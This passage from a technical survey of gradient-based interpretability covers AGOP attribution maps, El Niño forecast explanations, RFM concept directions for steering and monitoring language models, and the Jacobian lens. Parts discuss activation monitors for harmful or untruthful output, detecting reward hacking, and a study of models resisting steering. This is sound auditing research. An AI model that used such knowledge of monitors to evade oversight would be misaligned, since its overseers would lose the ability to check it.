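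In the last row, Katakam reports gains of 18 and 37 per cent over Integrated Gradients, but Integrated Gradients did worse than a random map and the weighted gradient only equalled one. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of a picture, scored best at 0.179. Katakam also deleted pixels in order of their scores to measure how quickly the network's confidence fell. On the realistic scenes, Integrated Gradients and both AGOP maps were within 0.001 of the random map, so this behavioural test gave no evidence for any of the three.

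Both AGOP maps discard the directions because they use only the matrix's diagonal. The benchmark therefore tests a ranking of pixels. The findings about digits, stars and eyes also came from diagonals, so they too are about pixel rankings.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) also used the off-diagonal entries, for tabular data. The method drops the AGOP's eigenvalues below 1 per cent of the largest, multiplies an input's gradient by the resulting matrix, and then multiplies each entry by that feature's difference from its average. The synthetic datasets had 20 features, but only five or six affected the label. The table shows the share of the total score that each method assigned to the irrelevant features, averaged over four random seeds. SHAP, one of the comparison methods, uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

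| Rule behind the labels | AGOP method | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7% | 16% | 25% | 75% |
| Nonlinear | 24% | 41% | 45% | 75% |
| Products of features | 40% | 50% | 53% | 70% |

The AGOP method also ranked the features most accurately on all three datasets, though on the nonlinear one its lead over SHAP was tiny.

These scores judge each method against the rule that generated the labels, which may differ from what the network learned. On the two harder datasets, the network fitted every training label, including those changed by random noise, but labelled only about 85 per cent of new examples correctly. It probably used the irrelevant features to some extent when it memorised the noisy labels. If so, a method that assigned those features some importance was partly right about the network, and the AGOP method's cleaner scores may partly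 describe the rule instead.

### Retraining after masking the flagged features

Masking can lower accuracy simply because the network was never trained on masked inputs. To avoid this, testers can also mask the flagged features in the training data and train a new network. If the new network does much worse than one trained with the same number of random features masked, the flagged features contain information that the others lack. If it does about as well, the flagged features may have been unimportant, or others may have replaced them. If someone masked the eyes and retrained the lipstick detector, the new network would probably learn to use the lips. Its accuracy might hardly fall, even though the original network relied on the eyes. Retraining is therefore a better test of which features in the data are informative than of which ones the original network used.

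Katakam ran this test on two real datasets, one for predicting whether a person has a high income and one for predicting credit-card default. Katakam ranked the features with each of five methods, then trained new networks without the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent. A lower average accuracy means a better ranking.

No method was consistently best across the income and credit data. On the income data, the original network was 81.5 per cent accurate. Average accuracy after masking ranged from 78.8 per cent for Integrated Gradients to 80.1 per cent for the AGOP method, which ranked last because masking reduced accuracy least. On the credit data, the original network was 77.4 per cent accurate, and average accuracy after masking ranged from 74.9 to 76.7 per cent, with the AGOP method third.

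The differences are small partly because of substitutes. On the income data, masking the top 5 to 10 per cent of features slightly raised accuracy for four of the five methods. The comparison didn't include a random ranking, so it can't show whether any of them did better than chance. Katakam suggests that the AGOP method suits individual predictions better than overall rankings. This is plausible, but the evidence for its accuracy on individual predictions comes only from the synthetic data.

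### Repeating the test on new data and new networks

A direction may overfit the inputs it was computed from. Cui and colleagues computed a universal perturbation from 200 small photographs. It changed 86.5 per cent of predictions on those photographs and 74.9 per cent on new ones. The drop is moderate, and the perturbation still changed far more predictions than a random pattern did.

Training new networks from different random starting weights tests the broader claim that the task and training recipe tend to produce the direction. If the direction changes between networks, each network's direction may still describe that network correctly, because the networks may have learned different things. Comparing whole subspaces, where possible, is more reliable than comparing single eigenvectors, because two eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues can swap places or mix.

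Cui and colleagues also tested each perturbation on four other networks with different designs. Each perturbation changed 80 to 93 per cent of the predictions of the network it came from, and 54 to 88 per cent of the predictions of the other four. They take this as a sign that the networks had found similar features. It also means such a perturbation is a poor guide to how one network differs from another.

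### Four scores for El Niño forecasts

The October 2026 study by Hui and colleagues includes the most varied set of tests so far. They trained networks on 10,000 years of output from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified simulator of the tropical Pacific, to forecast the sea temperature in the eastern Pacific up to 12 months ahead. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides the map into small patches, each explained more than 95 per cent of the variance ten months ahead.

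To explain a single forecast, the researchers multiply the input's difference from the average by the square root of the AGOP, G, and scale the result to length one:

e(x) = G^(1/2)(x − μ) / ‖G^(1/2)(x − μ)‖.

The explanation is a sum of the eigenvectors, each weighted by the square root of its eigenvalue and by how far the input lies along it. Unlike a single leading direction, it changes with the input and has a definite sign.

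They score an explanation in four ways, with 1 as the best result each time:

- Sensitivity is |∇f(x)·e| / ‖∇f(x)‖, the response to a small step along e as a fraction of the largest possible response.
- Attribution is a keep-only test. It keeps the part of the input's difference from average that lies along e, and divides the resulting change in the forecast by the full change. If the ratio is above 1 or below −1, the score is its inverse.
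- Robustness is the average dot product between e and the explanations for the nearest 1 per cent of training inputs.
- Coherence measures how smoothly the pattern varies between neighbouring points on the map. A checkerboard scores −1.

The table gives scores for the most extreme El Niño in the test data, ten months ahead. Each cell lists the scores for the convolutional network, the fully connected network and the transformer, in that order. GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines.

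| Method | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 0.36, 0.61, 0.32 | 0.83, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.89 | 0.80, 0.67, 0.34 |
| Gradient | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.20, 0.87, 0.04 | 0.41, 0.64, 0.46 | 0.51, 0.59, 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27, 0.16, 0.41 | 0.04, 0.14, 0.67 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.56 | 0.39, 0.38, 0.13 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.37, 0.14, 0.52 | 0.00, 0.16, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.64 | 0.48, 0.38, 0.13 |

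The AGOP explanation has the highest attribution, robustness and coherence for every network. The gradient has a sensitivity of 1 because it is by definition the direction of fastest change. The AGOP's sensitivity is the lowest of the four for the transformer, though a random direction among 2,162 inputs would average only about 0.02.

The AGOP's advantage also grows with the length of the forecast. For convolutional networks trained from five random seeds, all four methods were robust and smooth for forecasts one month ahead. At 12 months, the other methods' average robustness and coherence fell to between 0.38 and 0.55, while the AGOP averaged 0.80 for robustness and 0.72 for coherence.

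High scores on robustness, coherence and attribution are easier to get than they seem. A method that ignored the network and always returned the same smooth pattern would score 1 on robustness and close to 1 on coherence. A method that returned the input's difference from average would score exactly 1 on attribution, because the keep-only test would then keep the whole input. The AGOP explanation is a filtered version of that difference, so some of its high attribution may come from the input rather than the gradients. The unfiltered difference would be a useful control. High attribution means more when sensitivity is also high. For the fully connected network, the plain gradient did better on the two combined, with much higher sensitivity than the AGOP and almost the same attribution.

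The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, which are designed to divide credit among inputs rather than to give a direction of movement. For f = x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, −1), both methods correctly give each input a credit of 1, but moving the input in the direction (1, 1) leaves f unchanged.

The networks' explanations differed more than their forecasts did, in ways that forecast accuracy alone would not have revealed. The convolutional network's pattern was smooth, the fully connected network's pattern had small irregularities in the ocean currents, and the transformer's pattern had visible blocks with no obvious physical meaning.

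### Steering the simulator

Hui and colleagues tested the convolutional network's explanations on the simulator. They started the simulator from ten randomly chosen states in the test data and nudged it nine times over three months, until each state lay as far along the explanation's direction as the state that had preceded the extreme event. They then let the simulator run freely for ten months.

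The extreme El Niño had reached 4.45°C above normal. Nine of the ten nudged runs ended between 4.33 and 4.59°C, and the other reached 3.16°C. For La Niña, the cold counterpart, the reference was −2.14°C, and the nine completed runs ended between −1.86 and −1.46°C. The researchers excluded a tenth run because calculating its nudges failed. In a separate test, they started from the extreme events and moved the state back along the explanation, which weakened both events and eventually reversed them. Moving it further forward had little or no further effect.

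The researchers repeated the steering with directions from the other methods and with a composite. The composite is the average state before the strongest events and can be computed without a network. The AGOP direction produced the most warming on average. For cooling, the AGOP, the gradient and the composite were about equally strong, so the network's directions had little advantage over averaging past events. The researchers did not try random directions.

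These results are mainly about the simulator. An explanation could describe the network correctly and still fail to steer the simulator, if the network relied on an early sign of El Niño that doesn't cause it. The composite, in contrast, steers the simulator well but doesn't describe any network. The sensitivity and attribution scores measure the network's own response.

Ocean currents make up 54.5 per cent of the squared entries in the El Niño explanation, but their pattern has a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with the currents that typically precede strong events. Hui and colleagues therefore interpret the currents in the explanation as showing what the network responds to.

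Even for the simulator, the steering doesn't prove that the pattern in the explanation causes El Niño. The nudges were chosen to resemble the simulator's common variations as closely as possible, so they also moved other variables that usually change with the pattern. Any of those variables could have contributed to the effect.

An explanation that holds in the simulator may not hold in the real Pacific. This one has a deeper layer of warm water along the equator, which fits an established theory of how El Niño builds up. It also has a shallower layer in the southeast, which the simplest version of that theory doesn't predict. Hui and colleagues regard the southeastern part as a hypothesis that may hold only in the Zebiak–Cane model.

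## Can gradient directions locate a named concept in a language model?

The coordinates of a language model's activations have no names, so a direction among them means little to an auditor until someone ties it to a concept. One way to do this is to write prompts that do and don't involve the concept, train a recursive feature machine (RFM) to tell their activations apart, and take the leading direction of the RFM's AGOP. Directions found this way detect concepts accurately and often steer a model's answers, though directions found by simpler methods frequently work equally well. The gradients come from the RFM, not the language model, so they show what distinguishes the two sets of prompts rather than what the language model uses.

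### From labelled prompts to a direction

Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin published the method in *Science* in February 2026. For the concept "fear of marriage", it works like this:

1. Take about 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and write prompts that ask the model what it thinks of them. In half of the prompts, first tell the model to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Label that half 1 and the other half 0.
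2. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream after each layer, at one token near the end of the prompt.
3. At each layer, train an RFM to predict the label from the recorded vector.
4. Compute the AGOP of the trained RFM and take its leading eigenvector, v.
5. Choose the sign of v, which the AGOP leaves open. If positions along v correlate negatively with the labels, reverse v.

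To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at every token while the model writes, usually at nearly every layer:

h → h + εv.

A positive ε pushes the answer towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. To detect the concept in new text, the researcher measures how far the text's activations lie along v. This gives one score per layer, and a second small predictor combines the scores. Some tasks need more than one direction. The *Science* team kept six eigenvectors for a dataset with six classes.

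According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding a concept's directions and steering with them took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor. The team tried 512 concepts on open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. The concepts fall into five classes: fears, moods, experts in some subject, personas, and people who love a particular place. The team could not test closed models such as Claude because the method needs access to activations.

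A steered model can bring up the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked a Llama model which skill it would most like to master instantly. When they added a direction for love of Copenhagen, the model's answer was Danish, and the reason given was to chat with the locals.

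The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi, as UC San Diego reports. This doesn't seem to depend on gradients, however. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed directions for 1,036 concepts by simply subtracting one average activation from another. They used machine-written stories in five languages, and tested each direction on a language they had left out when computing it. The median AUROC was at least 0.997. (AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

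### Detecting a concept

The *Science* team compared its detectors with simpler predictors trained on the same activations and with language models asked to judge the text. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught and have a maximum of 1. The first three rows use activations from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Detector | Harmful content | Toxic content | Untruthful answers |
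|---|---|---|---|
| RFM at each layer, linear regression to combine | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.905 |
| Linear regression for both | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Logistic regression for both | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.907 |
| Asking the same Llama model | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

Reading the activations was much better than asking a model at detecting harmful and toxic content, but hardly better at detecting untruthful answers. Earlier versions of GPT had written many of those answers, which may have helped GPT-4o. The choice between an RFM and linear regression made little difference in any column, so these results are good evidence for monitoring activations but weak evidence for using gradients to do it. The team also detected hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up, and on one dataset its detector beat LLM-Check, an earlier method based on the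 model's self-consistency.

Random directions can also detect a concept with high accuracy. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested RFM directions as monitors on 11 tasks and four models, with random directions as a control. Guessing would be right about half the time. Averaged over layers and models, the RFM directions were right 95 per cent of the time and random directions 67 per cent. At the best layer for each task, the figures were 99 and 91 per cent. A random direction can do this well because the two sets of prompts in each task differ in so many ways. In one task, half the prompts ask for a program in C++ and half ask for one in Python, which a keyword search could probably tell apart. An auditor who reports that a direction detects a concept with 91 per cent accuracy at some layer may therefore have found a direction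 no better than a random one. The advantage of RFM directions is that they work at nearly every layer.

### Gradient directions against simpler ones

The main alternatives use the same labelled activations. Difference in means subtracts the average vector for label 0 from the average for label 1. Linear and logistic regression fit a weighted sum to the labels and use the weights as the direction. In this setting, principal component analysis (PCA) randomly pairs prompts with different labels and finds the main direction among the differences in their activations. This direction tends to be close to the difference in means.

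Davarmanesh and colleagues ran all five methods on the 512 concepts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They put five questions to the steered model for each concept, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed it. The first column of the table uses the token from the *Science* work, a marker that closes the heading of the model's turn. For the other columns, they picked one of the last four tokens separately at each layer, choosing the one with the highest attention to the instruction that sets up the concept. (Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each token takes from earlier ones.)

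| Method | Fixed token | Token chosen by attention | Fears only | Experts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 78.6% |
| Difference in means | 42.1% | 74.4% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| PCA | 40.9% | 73.8% | 75.0% | 56.9% |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 71.8% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% | 34.1% | 52.7% |

The RFM has the best average in both of the first two columns, but changing the token matters more than changing the method. An RFM steered the model towards only 10 per cent of fears with the fixed token, but 75 per cent with a different fixed token, the marker that opens the same heading. Someone who tried only the first of these tokens would have concluded that the model has no usable direction for most fears.

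With the better tokens, the RFM's lead over difference in means shrinks to four points and comes mostly from the expert concepts. Even that overall lead may be unreliable, because the answers or the judge's ratings seem to vary by several points from run to run. The benchmark keeps the best result over several steering strengths, so trying more strengths should never lower a score, but the RFM's score for places fell from 78 to 73 per cent when Davarmanesh and colleagues widened the range. Keeping the best result also overstates how well every method would work in practice, since a user would have to pick the strength beforehand.

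The choice of labels also affects the results. An instruction to play someone afraid of snakes has a large effect on a question about fears and little effect on a question about the colour of the sky, but both prompts get the label 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced that label with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction. This raised the RFM's average from 78.2 to 94.8 per cent and linear regression's from 50.8 to 83.5. Methods that fit a predictor have an advantage here, because difference in means and PCA can't use graded labels without modification. On one 70-billion-parameter model, however, graded labels lowered the RFM's score from 83.0 to 72.5 per cent, and the two kinds of label performed about equally after the researchers tripled the training data.

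Hsu and colleagues compared three of the methods on more practical tasks, such as reasoning step by step, shifting a review's sentiment and translating. They steered in two ways. One adds the same multiple of the direction everywhere. The other, contextual steering, computes the multiple from the current activation:

h → h + (c·h + b)v,

where the vector c and the number b are learned at each layer from ten examples of the desired output. The table averages the accuracy over 11 tasks and four models.

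| Direction | Fixed strength | Contextual strength |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 66% | 79% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 76% |
| Difference in means | 67% | 76% |
| Random | 29% | 62% |

At a fixed strength, the three learned directions perform almost equally well. They all do far better than a random direction, so they contain something specific to the task. With contextual strength, the RFM leads by about three points, but it has no lead on the smallest of the four models.

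In the last cell of the table, a random direction with a contextual strength performs nearly as well as an RFM direction with a fixed strength. On six of the 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning and translation, it was competitive even with an RFM direction with a contextual strength. Fitting c and b to the ten examples is evidently enough to produce the behaviour with almost any direction. Successful steering with a learned strength is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the concept, unless random directions fail under the same training.

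The gradient method showed its clearest advantage in the *Science* team's own tests. RFM directions were best at making a model rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, followed by the two regressions, while PCA did not produce one valid program. All the methods scored about the same on translation between human languages. The RFM seems most useful where the concept is narrow or the distinction is subtle. For moods, every method in the 512-concept benchmark succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time with the better tokens, so an auditor looking for a mood may as well subtract two averages.

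### The gradients belong to the predictor

In earlier sections, the gradients were usually those of the network under study. Here they are gradients of the RFM, which predicts the label from an activation at layer ℓ. The calculation uses only these activations, the labels and the RFM's kernel, so replacing all the later layers with random weights would make the language model produce nonsense but leave the concept direction at layer ℓ unchanged. The direction therefore can't, on its own, be evidence about how those layers use the activation.

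A small example shows how far apart the two things can be. Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates,

h = (c + n, n),

where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and n is some unrelated quantity that varies a lot. The rule h₁ − h₂ recovers c exactly. A predictor that has learned this rule has gradient (1, −1) everywhere, so the leading direction of its AGOP is (1, −1)/√2. But the concept itself changes the activation along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to h raises c by 2 and also lowers n by 1, so steering along the detector's direction changes something unrelated as well.

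Neither difference in means nor the detector gives the right direction in general. Difference in means gives (1, 0) here if n has the same average in both sets of prompts. If n averages 1 higher when the concept is present, difference in means gives (2, 1) because n contaminates it, while the detector's direction doesn't change.

If the later layers read only the second coordinate, the language model makes no use of c at this layer, even though the detector is perfect. Steering along (1, −1) would still change the output, because it changes n. A steering test therefore has to show that the output changes in the way the concept's name predicts, and more than it does for random directions. Even then, only a removal test can show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, and the 512-concept benchmark only adds directions.

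The labels may also track something other than the concept. In the benchmark, every prompt with label 1 contains an extra instruction and is longer, so a predictor could score perfectly by detecting the presence of an instruction, regardless of its content. Davarmanesh and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between the two sets of activations, such as token position, may be unrelated to the concept. The steered answers are evidence against this problem, because a direction for "has an extra instruction" would not make a model talk about Danish. If a detector has not been used for steering, the auditor could test for the problem by adding an irrelevant instruction of the same length to the other half of the prompts.

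Two directions can both detect a concept well and still differ substantially from each other. Scherbakov and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from only eight stories for the concept and eight for its opposite. These directions separated new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. But two directions for the same concept, computed from separate sets of eight, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity rose above 0.9 with 128 stories on each side and reached 0.99 with 500. An auditor who wants to interpret or compare directions, and not just detect the concept, needs to check that recomputing them from new data gives similar results.

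### When steering is unreliable

Steering can work on average but fail on many individual prompts, or shift the model's output the wrong way on some of them. Braun (2025) looked for warning signs of these failures in the training data. The study, a master's thesis titled *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that became widely available in February 2026, used difference-in-means directions on Llama 2-7B-Chat, with 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

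Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. One is how well the individual differences agree. Each training pair gives a difference vector dᵢ between an activation that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the steering direction is their mean, m. Braun measured the cosine similarity between each dᵢ and m. If every dᵢ has length one, the average of these similarities is

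(1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ·m/‖m‖ = m·m/‖m‖ = ‖m‖,

the length of the mean itself. A low value means that the differences point in many directions and mostly cancel, so their average describes few of them. The other property is how well the two sets of activations separate along m. Where they overlap a great deal, steering tends to be unreliable.

Rewording the training prompts did not help much. Braun compared seven prompt formats and found that they gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, but the directions performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model's activations, so no fixed vector can capture them.

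If that is right, an RFM solves only part of the problem. Its predictor can follow a curved boundary between the two sets of activations, and its AGOP can show that several directions matter, but steering with the leading eigenvector still adds the same vector to every activation. The gains from better tokens and graded labels suggest that some failures instead occur because the researcher measured the concept in the wrong place. Braun did not test RFM directions. Both of Braun's checks take little compute to run on them before any steering, but it is an open question whether the checks predict success for these directions.

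A steering test can also fail because the model corrects its answer while being steered. McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards talk of body positions while it answered a maths question. They found evidence that the model can detect that its answer has drifted off topic and correct it. The direction does affect the model in such cases, but a judge who reads only the final answer could miss the effect.

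### Someone has to name the concept first

All these methods need labelled examples, so they can only look for concepts that somebody has already thought of. To use difference in means as Scherbakov and colleagues do, the auditor must also name the concept's opposite, because the direction depends on which opposite is chosen. For reward hacking, they use genuine pursuit of a goal as the opposite.

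Automation makes long lists affordable. A language model wrote the stories from a one-sentence description of each pair, for about 48 cents per pair, and the researchers could check a model's activations against all 1,036 directions at once. This is useful when an auditor has a broad idea of what might be wrong. But if a model was trained to have an odd habit that isn't on the list, the check might find nothing, or only a faint signal along a related direction. The later eigenvectors of the RFM's AGOP don't help with this, since they too describe how the predictor separates the labels the auditor supplied.

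## What does a language model's averaged Jacobian measure?

The averaged Jacobian measures how a small change to a language model's activation alters its present and later outputs, on average over many texts. It comes from the model's own gradients and needs no labelled examples, unlike the concept directions from a recursive feature machine. Multiplying it by the model's unembedding gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary, so an auditor doesn't have to name the concepts in advance. Swapping the directions for two words often changes the model's answer in the way one would expect from swapping the words themselves. Effects that change sign from text to text can cancel, so the average gives more weight to consistent ones.

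### From an activation to a list of words

The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t, and h(L, t′) the final residual stream at position t′. A change at position t can affect the output there and at every later position, but not earlier ones. The averaged Jacobian for layer ℓ is

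J = E[∂h(L, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)],

where the average runs over positions t, positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts of 128 tokens, sampled from text like the model's training data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped one block short of the final layer, because including the last block sometimes added noise.

To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual last steps, normalisation and the unembedding matrix W:

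lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

This gives every token a score, and the auditor looks at the few with the highest scores. Each token also has a direction at layer ℓ, v = Jᵀw, where w is the token's row of W. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product v·h.

For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 processes the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens shows the intermediate results. The number 21 reaches the top of the list about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79 per cent, and the answer, 49, only in the last few layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise.

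Building the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each coordinate of the final residual stream, which usually has thousands of coordinates. After that, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication. A lens built from only ten prompts beat the older methods described below. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the released code differs slightly from the formula by adding up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, which gives more weight to positions early in a text.

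The direction v is only approximately the average gradient of the token's logit, because the final normalisation divides by the size of the residual stream, which varies from text to text. *REVEAL* (2026) therefore distinguishes averaging the Jacobians first from averaging the gradients of the logits. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) explains that rescaling the residual stream at one layer changes the size of J there but not the word lists. Comparing the sizes of J at two layers therefore doesn't show which layer matters more.

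A ranked list often contains many near-synonyms. To get a shorter inventory, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the activation as a sum of a few token directions:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ, with every c at least zero and k usually no more than 25.

The limit on k is essential because there are more tokens than coordinates, so without it many different combinations could reproduce the same activation. The researchers call the set of such short sums the J-space. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance of the activations beyond what random directions would explain, so the lens does not capture most of what the residual stream contains.

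### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation. This amounts to setting J to the identity matrix, which assumes that the remaining layers leave every direction unchanged. That assumption is reasonable near the output, where the two lenses agree, but less so in earlier layers.

The tuned lens applies a linear map plus a constant at each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. The map can therefore use anything in the activation that correlates with that prediction. On a prompt where reaching the answer, "red", requires identifying Mars, the tuned lens gives "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the layers. The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but only fragments of words before about 58 per cent of the way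 through.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts where the model has to work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked the concept highest on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens came last. When the task was to predict the model's next token, the tuned lens was best and the Jacobian lens worst. An auditor who chose a lens by how well it predicts the output would therefore pick the tuned lens, which was the worst at showing intermediate steps in this comparison.

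### Swapping one word for another

A readout can identify the right concept using a direction that the later layers don't use. To test whether the later layers use the readout's directions, the researchers measured an activation's coordinates along two token directions, such as "spider" and "ant", and swapped the two coordinates. They left everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model then answered 6 instead of 8.

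Token directions come from effects on output tokens, so their influence on which word the model outputs is unsurprising. To check whether these directions are special, the researchers also found concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into two parts: a lens component, which is a sum of 16 token directions, and a remainder. The lens component held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

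The table gives the results of two tests. In the first, the model picks an item in a category, such as a sport, and then names it. A swap succeeds if the new item reaches the model's top five outputs. The second test uses 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider. A swap succeeds if the top answer changes to match the new concept. The concept vectors for the second test came from prompts that imply the intermediate concept in different ways, and their lens components accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

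| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions | 88% | 60% |
| Lens component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers stopped later layers from restoring the concept along the token directions. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared, which suggests that it acted through those directions. The two-step result is stronger evidence because the model never outputs the concept being swapped. The researchers also found that swapping the intermediate concept takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the "spider" direction isn't just the direction for "8".

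In the naming test, the researchers scaled every change to the same length. Before scaling, a component with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the scaling magnifies it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The test shows that a change along the lens component has a far larger effect than an equally long change along the remainder, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes in ordinary use.

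An ablation test is closer to ordinary use. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active token directions, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely dropped on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification.

Swapping these directions does not change every use the model makes of a concept. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a test that applied the same swap to several different questions, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer, or 101 at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, as with number words.

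### What averaging keeps and cancels

A Jacobian from a single text reflects both the model's general tendencies and effects specific to that text. Averaging over many texts is meant to keep the general tendencies. How well this works depends on how consistent the effects are from text to text.

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates. The first represents the topic, and raising it always makes topic words a little more likely. The second represents whether a claim is true. Raising it makes "yes" much more likely after "Is that right?" and much less likely after "Is that wrong?". In the two contexts, the Jacobians might be

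J₁ = (1, 0; 0, 3) and J₂ = (1, 0; 0, −3),

where a semicolon separates the rows. Their average is (1, 0; 0, 0). The second coordinate has three times the effect of the first in both contexts, but every token direction built from the average ignores it. If 80 per cent of the texts asked "Is that right?", the average effect would be 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, so what the lens picks up also depends on the mix of texts. Averaging outer products would keep the second coordinate but lose the sign that tells the lens which word to name. *JLD* (2026) does average outer products in what it calls a Jacobian lens for image encoders, where the aim is to measure distances between pictures and not to name concepts.

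Ostrow, Qian and colleagues turned this into a general account in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which appeared in October. For a direction v of length one, they define three quantities:

- The magnitude a is the average length of the response to v, over all contexts and later positions.
- The consistency across positions, ρ_τ, compares the length of the response after averaging over later positions with its length before. It is 1 if the response is the same at every later token and 0 if it cancels out.
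- The consistency across contexts, ρ_c, makes the same comparison for averaging over contexts.

Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, so the product is the length of Jv. The leading singular value of J, the most by which it can stretch any direction, is therefore

σ₁ = max over v of ρ_c(v) · ρ_τ(v) · a(v).

If each coordinate in the example has a steady effect over later tokens, the topic coordinate scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the truth coordinate scores 0 × 1 × 3 = 0. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any network. None of its factors involves how much the activations vary along v, so a leading direction can account for almost none of their variance. This fits the small share of variance that Gurnee and colleagues measured in the J-space.

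The average can also differ greatly from every matrix that went into it. If one context has the Jacobian (9, 0; 0, 1) and another has (1, 0; 0, 9), each has a clear leading direction, but their average, (5, 0; 0, 5), stretches every direction equally. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models, on texts ranging from recipes to Python code, and plotted how their singular values and vectors differ from those of the average. The plots are a good reason not to treat the average as a typical Jacobian, though they don't show which concepts it loses.

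The researchers tested the theory on small transformers that had to track three hidden variables. They changed one factor at a time, such as how long a variable kept its value or how fast it rotated through its states. The singular directions of J almost always picked out the variables in the predicted order. The exception to the theory's numbers came when one variable's sign flipped at random half the time. An ideal predictor's responses should have cancelled completely, but the transformer's were much more consistent. A network can avoid cancellation if it works out whether the sign has flipped before the layer being measured and stores the corrected value. In the example, a coordinate for "the answer is yes" would survive averaging even though one for "the claim is true" does not.

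The same analysis leads to other lenses, which multiply the response τ tokens later by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. These ω-J-lenses pick out effects that oscillate at frequency ω, while the ordinary lens picks out steady ones. Ostrow and colleagues suggest using them to look for syntax, which changes from word to word, but have tried them only on the toy task.

### The averaged Jacobian as a regression

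An earlier account, from August 2026, treats the lens as a regression. Yan, Ding and colleagues, in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), consider the function f that takes an activation h to the average of the final residual streams from that position on. The linear map that best predicts f(h) from h, in the least-squares sense, is

B = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

By Stein's lemma, B equals the average Jacobian of f if h is normally distributed. On this reading, J gives the best linear forecast of the model's future states.

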